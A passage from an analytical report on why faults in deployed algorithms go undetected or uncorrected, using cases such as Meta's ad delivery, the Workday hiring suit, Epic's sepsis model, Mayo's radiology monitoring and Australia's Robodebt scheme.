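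Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where the settlement's targets don't apply. When the auditors labelled the same hair advertisement as a job or credit offer, 55–60% of its audience was Black, close to the uncorrected figure. The test was small, with one advertisement and three audiences, but the official reviewer doesn't run it. The reviewer, a firm that Meta proposed and pays, recalculates the results from figures that Meta supplies. Court oversight of even the housing system was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

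Paired advertisements show that the platform's software caused the skew, because everything the advertiser controls is the same, but they don't show that the software predicted badly. Men may click more often on advertisements for mechanics' jobs, and Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, note that forcing equal delivery would then reduce clicks even if every prediction were perfect. The audits also found that Meta's fairness system cut the number of people an advertisement reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%.

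European equality bodies have not treated accurate prediction as a defence. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reported for CNN. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute accepted that Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October. Reuters reported that Meta rejected the French ruling (*Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

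The detection lag is unknown because nobody outside the platforms can say when the skew began. Corpus and Koenecke trace the first public evidence to 2013, when a researcher found that Google's advertising service showed advertisements for arrest records more often alongside Black names. They studied a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google and wanted equal numbers of men and women to see the advertisements. From April to November 2024, Google showed them disproportionately to users it labelled male. In this case the agency could see the imbalance in Google's reports, and it reduced the gap by splitting its budget between separate campaigns, which used Google's gender labels without excluding users who had no label.

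### Whether a lawsuit can open hiring data

Outsiders can't test hiring software as easily, because they would need to send thousands of convincing applications. *Mobley v. Workday* is a test of whether a court can obtain the records instead. The suit alleges that Workday's recruitment software, which it sells to more than 11,500 organisations, disadvantages applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for 80 to 100 jobs from 2018 onwards, complained to the federal employment regulator in 2021 and sued in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

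So far the plaintiffs have obtained little that would let them compare groups. They asked for the group membership of people in the data Workday used to evaluate bias, and Workday answered that "no such data exists", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday could withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. It also ruled that Workday did not control its customers' applicant records, which belong to the employers under Workday's standard contract. Some of those employers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The court did order Workday to hand over the diversity filings on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools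 to hire.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data obtained contained no ages. It also said that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak, because people who got the job have little reason to join such a lawsuit.

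The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has ruled on whether the software discriminates. About eight years after Mobley's first applications, the case still lacks a basic comparison of selection rates by age. The ruling on bias tests may also discourage openness elsewhere. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests so that the results stay privileged.

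### The conflict over recording race

Keeping race out of a decision doesn't always prevent racial disparities. The hospital algorithm excluded race and the IRS never had it, but disparities arose in both because costs and tax credits differed by race. The hospital's gap was much easier to find because the hospital still had race in its records. A rule against holding data on race can therefore hide violations of a rule against using race in decisions.

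There are good reasons to limit the collection of data on people's origins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, so holding the information contributed to the harm. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin except on specified grounds. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

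Inferring people's race or sex instead of asking them still compromises their privacy. The usual method requires surnames and addresses, and it assigns people labels they didn't choose. Corpus and Koenecke report that labels bought from data brokers have proved less accurate than a coin toss. Google has no gender label for some users, who are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so an audit that leaves them out may miss the people most at risk.

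Mistaken labels also shrink the apparent gap. Suppose an auditor comparing two groups of equal size puts a fifth of each in the wrong one. Selection rates of 10% and 8% will look like 9.6% and 8.4%, and the auditor will need about 8,900 people per group to detect the gap instead of about 3,200. In the tax study, an earlier method of handling inferred race could not even have shown whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

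One compromise is to withhold data on race from the people and software making decisions, while a separate team collects it for a sample. Elzayn and colleagues came close to this when they matched some taxpayers to race data held elsewhere in government, without adding a question to the tax return. This is practical for a national agency or a large platform. An employer with a few hundred applicants a year would still need to pool its records with other employers before it could learn much from comparing outcomes by race.

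## The view that nobody is made to measure, and the evidence from hospital models

The risk score that ranked Black patients too low stayed in use for years, although the hospital already held the records that showed the error. The second explanation for long detection lags is that most long-running errors are similar, in that a routine check could have found them but nobody had the duty, time or money to run it. Hospitals are a good place to test this explanation because most American hospitals use predictive models and record many of the outcomes themselves within days.

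### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record systems to more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict the condition. Epic had built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

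By June 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model. That month University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in their own health system. They measured an AUROC of 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* that Epic's fact sheet had listed 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

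The Michigan team compared stored scores with what happened to the patients. Other hospitals with the model held similar records and could have done the same. The patients' stays were from 2018 and 2019, so roughly three years passed between the model's release and when the results were published. How much harm the model did in that time is less clear, because doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert and the study measured accuracy, not deaths.

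Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The definition can make a large difference. Dutta and colleagues tested the model's second version against three standard definitions of sepsis in the same 198,494 encounters and got a different AUROC for each: 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A vendor and a hospital that define sepsis differently can therefore report different figures for the same model without either being wrong.

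### How an evaluation can flatter an alarm

A prediction that arrives after the doctor has acted may look accurate without helping anyone. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rose when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. The patient might then meet the formal criteria for sepsis some hours later. Suppose that, out of 100 patients with sepsis, a model flags 30 before the doctor suspects anything and another 40 only afterwards. Its measured detection rate is 70% if the evaluation counts every score up to the formal onset, but 30% if it stops counting at the doctor's first suspicion. The Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, which partly explains why their figure was lower than Epic's.

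Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the first version of the model in two Houston emergency departments and found a median warning time of 0 minutes. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

The second version depends less on what doctors have already done, though the result varies with which action researchers treat as the first sign that doctors suspect sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' data, its AUROC under the most common research definition stayed at about 0.89 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

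Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. A patient-level evaluation reduces a whole hospital stay to one score. A prediction-level evaluation checks each score against whether sepsis follows within a set time, such as eight hours. If a patient sets off a false alarm on each of the first three days in hospital, then develops sepsis on the fourth day shortly after another alert, the patient-level method records one success. The prediction-level method also records the three false alarms, which is closer to what the nurses would experience.

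Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied both methods to the second version in 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. The patient-level method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. It gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one, compared with 0.62 and 24 at the prediction level. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after each alarm. When the researchers simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms had silenced later correct ones.

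The patient-level method discards false alarms that go off long before the onset of sepsis. Its score is also higher because patients without sepsis typically left within five hours and had little time to set off a false alarm. But 0.62 may be too low an estimate for other hospitals. The Boston hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, and the figure averages separate results for each hour after admission. With a tuned model and the same eight-hour limit, Dutta and colleagues found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84.

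### A better second version

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It used a different type of model and could be tuned on a hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its patient-level AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently alongside it. This time, Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, agreed with the outside results. The model had clearly improved, and Epic had addressed several faults that outside researchers had found.

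Most of its alarms were still false. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. When each prediction was counted separately, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed widely between hospitals. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it copied Emory's setting. The model did better at hospitals where more patients arrived with sepsis than developed it there. Michigan also had to exclude 30% of its sepsis cases from the test. Those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score that early.

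These validations have their own selective labels problem. Wong and colleagues' definition counts patients as septic only if doctors ordered antibiotics and tested their body fluids for infection, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as a correct negative. An alert can also prompt those orders and so help create the label that confirms it. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the second version arrived, which makes this less of a worry, though all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

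### How many hospitals check their models

In 2024, the main national survey of hospital information technology asked for the first time about monitoring after installation. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI that year. Of those, 58% monitored or evaluated all or most of their models after installation, and another 20% or so did this for some or a few.

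Later papers left out this distinction. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and reported that 58.1% of hospitals conducted monitoring, without mentioning those that monitored only some models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) then cited the figure as evidence that "only 58.1%" monitored at all. The survey's figure for any monitoring was 79%.

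Even 79% may overstate the amount of useful checking. Hospitals described their own practices, only about half of them responded, and the results do not distinguish a weekly test from an annual meeting. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, yet 18% of respondents did not know whether anyone monitored the models. Three-quarters of hospitals said that several people or committees were accountable for evaluation, which could increase scrutiny or lead each to assume that another is doing the work.

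Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that evaluated bias rose from 44% to 57%. Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those in a wider health system were more likely to run local checks.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases and found only 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after development, few of which monitored a system in live use. They excluded unpublished reports, so some hospitals may be monitoring their models without publishing the results. Hospitals are also adopting tools that the 58% figure does not cover. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year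 earlier, most often to write clinical notes from recorded consultations.

### What Mayo found when it started counting

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Its team began serious monitoring only in spring 2024 (Cook, Klug and colleagues, *State of the AI*, 2026). Before then, the team often learned of a problem when radiologists complained that results were missing.

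One of the most useful checks was a weekly count of how often each algorithm had run, which required no knowledge of the right answers. The count fell to zero for two of them. One, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, had stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the text label that the routing software looked for. A change to the hospital's computer systems had cut off the other, which outlines organs around the prostate for radiotherapy. Neither algorithm had malfunctioned, so an alarm for software errors would have detected nothing.

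A third problem took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing, and when it failed, the median time to produce the outlines rose from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists who check its work noticed the failures from the start, but they reported them one at a time, and each case looked unique. Nobody saw the pattern until the 2024 annual review, when the team compared failed and successful scans. Many of the failures came from a new type of CT scanner, whose images were larger and had thinner slices than those the algorithm was trained on.

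These examples support the view that simple, routine checks can shorten detection lags. They are weaker evidence that such checks catch wrong outputs, because an algorithm can run the usual number of times every week and still outline the wrong tissue. Mayo relies mainly on staff reports to find these mistakes. For three algorithms, it also saves the outlines that specialists have corrected, which serve as labels.

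### Cost, slow outcomes and local differences

Hospitals reply that they lack the staff to do this work. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, who named a lack of time and resources among their biggest difficulties. They most often monitored AI by manually comparing its past results with radiologists' reports. Some said that vendors gave little guidance, and some thought that vendors should compensate hospitals for collecting performance data. The researchers sought radiologists interested in AI, so ordinary departments may well do less monitoring.

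Vendors depend on hospitals for the data. The radiologists described slow approvals for sharing patient records, which limited what vendors could monitor. Local differences also make monitoring harder, because good results at one hospital are weak evidence of how a model will perform at another. The first version of the sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This variation is a good reason for a vendor not to promise a single accuracy figure, but it makes local checks more necessary.

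Small hospitals probably see enough cases to detect a large fault, though they might object that they see too few to measure anything. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, enough to estimate the AUROC at 0.89, give or take 0.03. A result as poor as Michigan's 0.63 would have stood out. One such hospital could collect as many cases in about a year. Detecting a decline of two or three points would take far longer, and someone would still have to extract the data.

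Delayed outcomes are a better reason for not measuring accuracy with some models than with others. Sepsis usually appears within days, but a model that misses a slow-growing cancer on a scan may seem correct for years. In such cases a hospital can count how often the model runs, as Mayo does, or try to estimate its accuracy without labels, but neither replaces the eventual diagnosis.

### What the law requires

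In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Since 2 February 2026, the agency's quality rules for manufacturers have also incorporated an international standard that calls for gathering feedback on products after sale. These duties depend largely on somebody noticing an event. A doctor who receives no sepsis alert has no obvious malfunction to report, and no general FDA rule requires hospitals to measure the accuracy of the models they use. Some software that supports clinical decisions is outside the agency's authority. Conteh and colleagues point out that several federal agencies each oversee part of hospital AI, but none is responsible for a system over its whole life.

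The European Union's AI Act goes further in Article 72, which requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider about risks. The Act largely lets the provider decide in its plan how often to check the system and what to measure.

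As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, Article 72 does not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices, but they already have to carry out post-market surveillance under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021.

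### Poor results and continued use

A duty to measure would help only if hospitals acted on the results. Harris Health, which runs the two Houston emergency departments, switched on the first version of the sepsis model in December 2022. By then, the Michigan study had been public for almost 18 months, and Epic had released the second version the month before. Harris Health had collected data before the launch to check quality, and Ostermayer and colleagues later analysed 145,885 encounters from 2023. In November 2024, they reported that, looking six hours ahead, the model had caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and that 7.6% of its alerts had been correct.

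Many other organisations also kept the first version. In May 2025, 125 were using it and 78 were using the second, according to figures Epic gave Dutta and colleagues. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the first. Some of them may have tested it and found it good enough, since Tuttle and colleagues cite outside validations with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. For the others, a lack of measurement could explain why they kept it during the three years before the Michigan study, but not during the four years after it, when the results were public.

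## The view that errors were reported and dismissed, and the case of Robodebt

The third explanation for long lags is that somebody usually notices a serious error early and reports it, but the people in charge dismiss the report. For example, some hospitals kept the first version of the sepsis model for years after researchers had published its faults. If this explanation is right, better monitoring would do little to shorten the lags, because the people in charge would ignore its warnings too.

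Robodebt is an unusually well-documented example, because the Royal Commission could compel witnesses and saw internal emails and drafts.

### How income averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed only totals for longer periods. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, divided the total evenly among the fortnights. If the result was higher than the income a person had reported, the department asked for an explanation. If it got no answer, or one it didn't accept, it raised a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee", as Kyrou (2024), a judge, explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*.

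Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work and claims a benefit of A$400 a fortnight for the next 13. This invented benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income and receives the full amount.

| | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
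| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$400 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none claimed | A$400 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$250 |

The department concludes that it overpaid her by A$150 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$1,950. With the fee, it bills her A$2,145 for money she was entitled to.

Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. It is least suitable for people with casual or seasonal work. An analysis in Austaxpolicy points out that students are particularly likely to be misjudged, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

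### Five years of warnings

Human Services devised the scheme, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. In December 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand that year, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), which condenses the Royal Commission's findings. The department therefore had evidence of inaccuracy before it sent the first letter, although some debts may have differed by only a few dollars, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

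Social Services repeated its objections in January 2015. Human Services responded by deleting the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft briefing while keeping the method. In March a cabinet committee approved a proposal which stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

In May and June 2015 the department tested the process on 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond, far more than it had assumed. The process used averaging to calculate debts for people who did not respond. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but a manager decided not to send it. Early in 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her supervisor and more senior staff that the process could not gather enough information to calculate debts properly.

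The online version of the scheme started in July 2016. SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected* reported that the department raised more than 133,000 debts in the next six months. By December, recipients and whistleblowers were telling journalists that the system was making mistakes. Taylor wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

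That month the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The office received 331 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and March 2017, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017). Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman. It then handed the advice over with a newer opinion that contradicted it and a false claim that Human Services had changed the process to address the earlier concerns. The Royal Commission also found that Campbell had told staff to stop preparing legal advice that a colleague had requested, because she worried that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

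The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017, criticised the system's fairness and usability but did not examine whether it was legal. Both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. Human Services had suspended averaging for some unfinished reviews in February, but the suspension ended in August.

In March 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled in one recipient's case that averaging could not prove a debt. Human Services neither appealed nor applied the ruling to anyone else. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid for the advice but did not have it finalised or send it to the minister.

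Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, sued in 2019. In March the government's solicitors told Human Services that Masterton had a good chance of winning, and recommended senior advice. The department took five months to prepare its request to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who gave an opinion against averaging on 24 September. The minister did not learn of the opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and later that month the Federal Court ruled that Amato's debt was unlawful.

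The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell of Human Services, who intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when cabinet approved the scheme. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because important admissions they had made to investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

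### The people and money involved

The University of Sydney (2023) counts 794,000 debts against about 526,000 people. The earlier figure of 433,000 people probably covers only those whose debts relied on averaging. In the scheme's last three financial years, the department used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts.

The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, according to the 2021 Federal Court judgment that approved the first class-action settlement. The government agreed to refund that money and cancelled the unpaid averaged debts.

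The scheme's finances should also have prompted questions. The government had expected to save A$4.77 billion, but it saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the 2026 settlement. By early 2017, the department had collected only 8% of the money it was demanding, which Campbell attributed mostly to people paying in instalments.

### When recognition came

Robodebt's detection lag depends on which event counts as recognition. The table lists 55 months of harm, from the April 2015 starting date used earlier to the correction in November 2019. Counting from the May 2015 trial would shorten the total by about a month.

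| Event treated as recognition | Detection lag | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice and accuracy test, 2014 | none | 55 months |
| Meeting at which Social Services officials saw slides on averaging, March 2016 | 11 months | 44 months |
| Public criticism, January 2017 | 21 months | 34 months |
| Solicitor-General's opinion, September 2019 | 53 months | 2 months |

The 2014 date is debatable because the lawyers were assessing a proposal, and Wilson later said she had not known that Human Services would go ahead with averaging. The Royal Commission did not accept that she was still unaware after the 2016 meeting. The 2019 date seems far too late, since the Solicitor-General confirmed an objection that government lawyers had raised almost five years earlier. The Royal Commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. If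 detection is dated to then, more than 60% of the delay was correction lag. This supports the view that dismissal did more than ignorance to prolong the harm, although ignorance could explain much of the first 21 months.

### How the burden of proof moved

Organisations can dismiss complaints without anyone deciding to ignore them, by making the complainant prove the error. Before the online system, a compliance officer who couldn't get payslips from a recipient would generally use legal powers to demand the records from the employer. Meers, Durvasula and two colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff explained in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that under Robodebt this work fell almost entirely on recipients. The change allowed the department to go from about 20,000 investigations a year to about 20,000 letters a week.

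The letters could ask about income from up to six financial years earlier. Nobody had warned people to keep their payslips for that long, and some could no longer contact their former employers. Others had moved and never received the letter. The New Daily's *Centrelink debt system a 'success'* (2017) reported that a leaked memo told frontline staff to send people back to the website and not to cancel a review "under any circumstances".

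Even the watchdog partly accepted this arrangement. Meers and colleagues called the debts accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made its decision. By that standard, the student's A$2,145 debt would count as accurate until she found her payslips.

### Settling each case alone

A second way of discounting complaints is to correct individual cases without asking whether they have a common cause. First-stage tribunal hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so a recipient preparing for a hearing had no way of knowing that most decisions on averaging went against the method. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114.

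The department's lawyers generally concluded that they had no grounds to challenge the adverse decisions. Human Services did not tell the tribunal about those decisions in later cases, and it kept using averaging on the basis that some tribunal members still accepted it. In May 2018 a lawyer advised against a challenge partly because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read the March 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

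The same thing happened with more serious cases. Five days after Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt. The Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a court ruling on the averaging method. When people with alleged debts died by suicide, the department sometimes reviewed how it had handled the individual case, but it never reviewed the scheme as a whole.

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how isolation can keep a fault hidden. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system, from 1999, and its errors made money appear to be missing from local branches. Branch managers had to make up the shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. Many had called the helpline and been told that nobody else was having the problem. They couldn't check that claim, because only the Post Office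 and its supplier, Fujitsu, could compare calls from across the country. A group action by 555 people eventually brought the cases together, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

### Why few complaints don't mean few errors

Ministers also treated the small number of complaints as evidence that Robodebt worked. In a radio interview, Christian Porter, then social services minister, cited 276 complaints from 169,000 completed reviews, a rate of 0.16%, as a sign of success (Porter, in *Centrelink Debt*). Alan Tudge, the human services minister, said only 1.6% of people with a debt notice had asked for a formal review.

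Suppose a department sends out 10,000 notices and 30% are wrong. Ten percent of the people who receive a wrong notice complain, as do 2% of those who receive a correct one.

| | Notices | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Right | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4.4% | 440 |

An official who treats the number of complaints as the number of errors will think 95.6% of the notices were right, when only 70% were. In this example, the complaint rate could not exceed 10% even if every notice were wrong.

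The error rate can be worked out from the complaint rate, but only by someone who knows how readily people complain. If *c* is the overall complaint rate, *a* the rate among wronged people and *b* the rate among everyone else, then:

error rate = (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose the overall complaint rate *c* is 4.4% and the rate among correctly treated people *b* is 2%. The error rate is then 80% if 5% of wronged people complain, 30% if 10% do, and 13% if 20% do. A deployer can therefore lower its complaint rate by making it harder to complain, without correcting any errors.

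The department's own figures showed that the complaint count meant little. About 20% of its letters in the second half of 2016 led to no debt once the person had responded. If the same was true of Porter's 169,000 reviews, about 33,800 people had shown that they owed nothing, more than 120 for every complaint he counted. The Mandarin's *Losing oxygen to leakers and the media* reported that the department objected to calling this an error rate, because the first letter only asked for information. The objection is reasonable, but the 20% also excludes everyone who received a false debt and couldn't disprove it.

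People may also have struggled to complain. By January 2017, callers to Centrelink had heard an engaged signal more than 42 million times that financial year, according to The New Daily.

### What officials could reasonably have believed

Officials in a large welfare system receive many complaints unrelated to a faulty rule. Human Services received 168,709 complaints in 2016–17, according to department figures quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2017). About 16% concerned the phone system, including waiting times and dropped calls. Only a quarter were about a decision, outcome or payment, and some of those came from people who had not been paid. The total was up 48% on the previous year, which deserved an explanation, but officials couldn't tell from it whether averaging was the cause.

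Tudge also said that requests for formal review were about as common as they had been under the old manual system. This comparison is a better argument than the raw complaint rate, but it is still weak because the two systems made different demands on people. Someone who has already failed to find six-year-old payslips may see no point in asking for a review.

Some senior people asked questions and received bad answers. Renée Leon, who replaced Campbell as head of Human Services in 2017, read about an adverse tribunal decision the following year and asked, "Did we make an error?" The department's chief lawyer told her it had not, and later assured her that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found no reasonable basis for that assurance. A later minister was told in a briefing that the scheme's legal basis was sound. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*,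 puts much of the blame on the heads of legal teams who did not pass on their staff's doubts. In such cases the warning never reached the person who could have acted on it, so saying that this person dismissed it may be misleading.

Witnesses also disagreed about what they had known. Campbell accepted that the cabinet proposal was apt to mislead but said her failure to correct it was an oversight. The Royal Commission did not believe her. It also rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The anti-corruption commission cleared both of corrupt conduct as defined in its own law, which is a narrower question than whether they should have stopped the scheme.

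Politics and hindsight are further reasons for caution. The Labor Party promised the Royal Commission during an election campaign against the government responsible for Robodebt. An inquiry into a disaster also collects the warnings that turned out to be right, and nobody has counted how many similar warnings officials received about programmes that worked. But politics and hindsight can't explain why officials hid the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, since they would have had little reason to conceal a warning they considered baseless.

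### Telling a faulty system from ordinary complaints

The share of complaints that are justified is more informative than the number of complaints. In the example above, 300 of the 440 complaints, or 68%, were justified. If only 1% of notices were wrong and people complained at the same rates, there would be 208 complaints, of which 10, or 5%, would be justified. The faulty system gets only about twice as many complaints, but the justified share is about 14 times as high.

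This works only if the reviewer is independent and looks for new evidence. A reviewer who accepts the averaged figure as proof will reject the student's complaint, and the department will record it as unfounded. The tribunal was a much better test because its members could ask whether averaging proved anything.

The department then needs to sort the justified complaints by cause. If they involve lost letters, typing mistakes and misread payslips, the department probably has many small problems. If hundreds of unrelated people say that the department spread their income over months when they weren't working, the fault is in the rule. Human Services had summaries of the tribunal cases by April 2017, so it could have sorted the complaints this way within two years of the pilot.

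A random check would also include people who never complain. The department could have drawn 100 notices at random and used its legal powers to get the pay records from employers. If 30% of all notices were wrong, it would almost certainly have found between 20 and 40 wrong ones in the sample. A small sample is enough because the errors are common, unlike the missed fraud cases discussed earlier. AI companies have a harder task when users report that a model such as Claude has got worse, since there may be no record like a payslip to check the reports against.

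The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou believes these rules would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017, but acknowledges that a department could still try to avoid a ruling by settling the case.

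## Why harm to welfare claimants and migrants goes unrecognised

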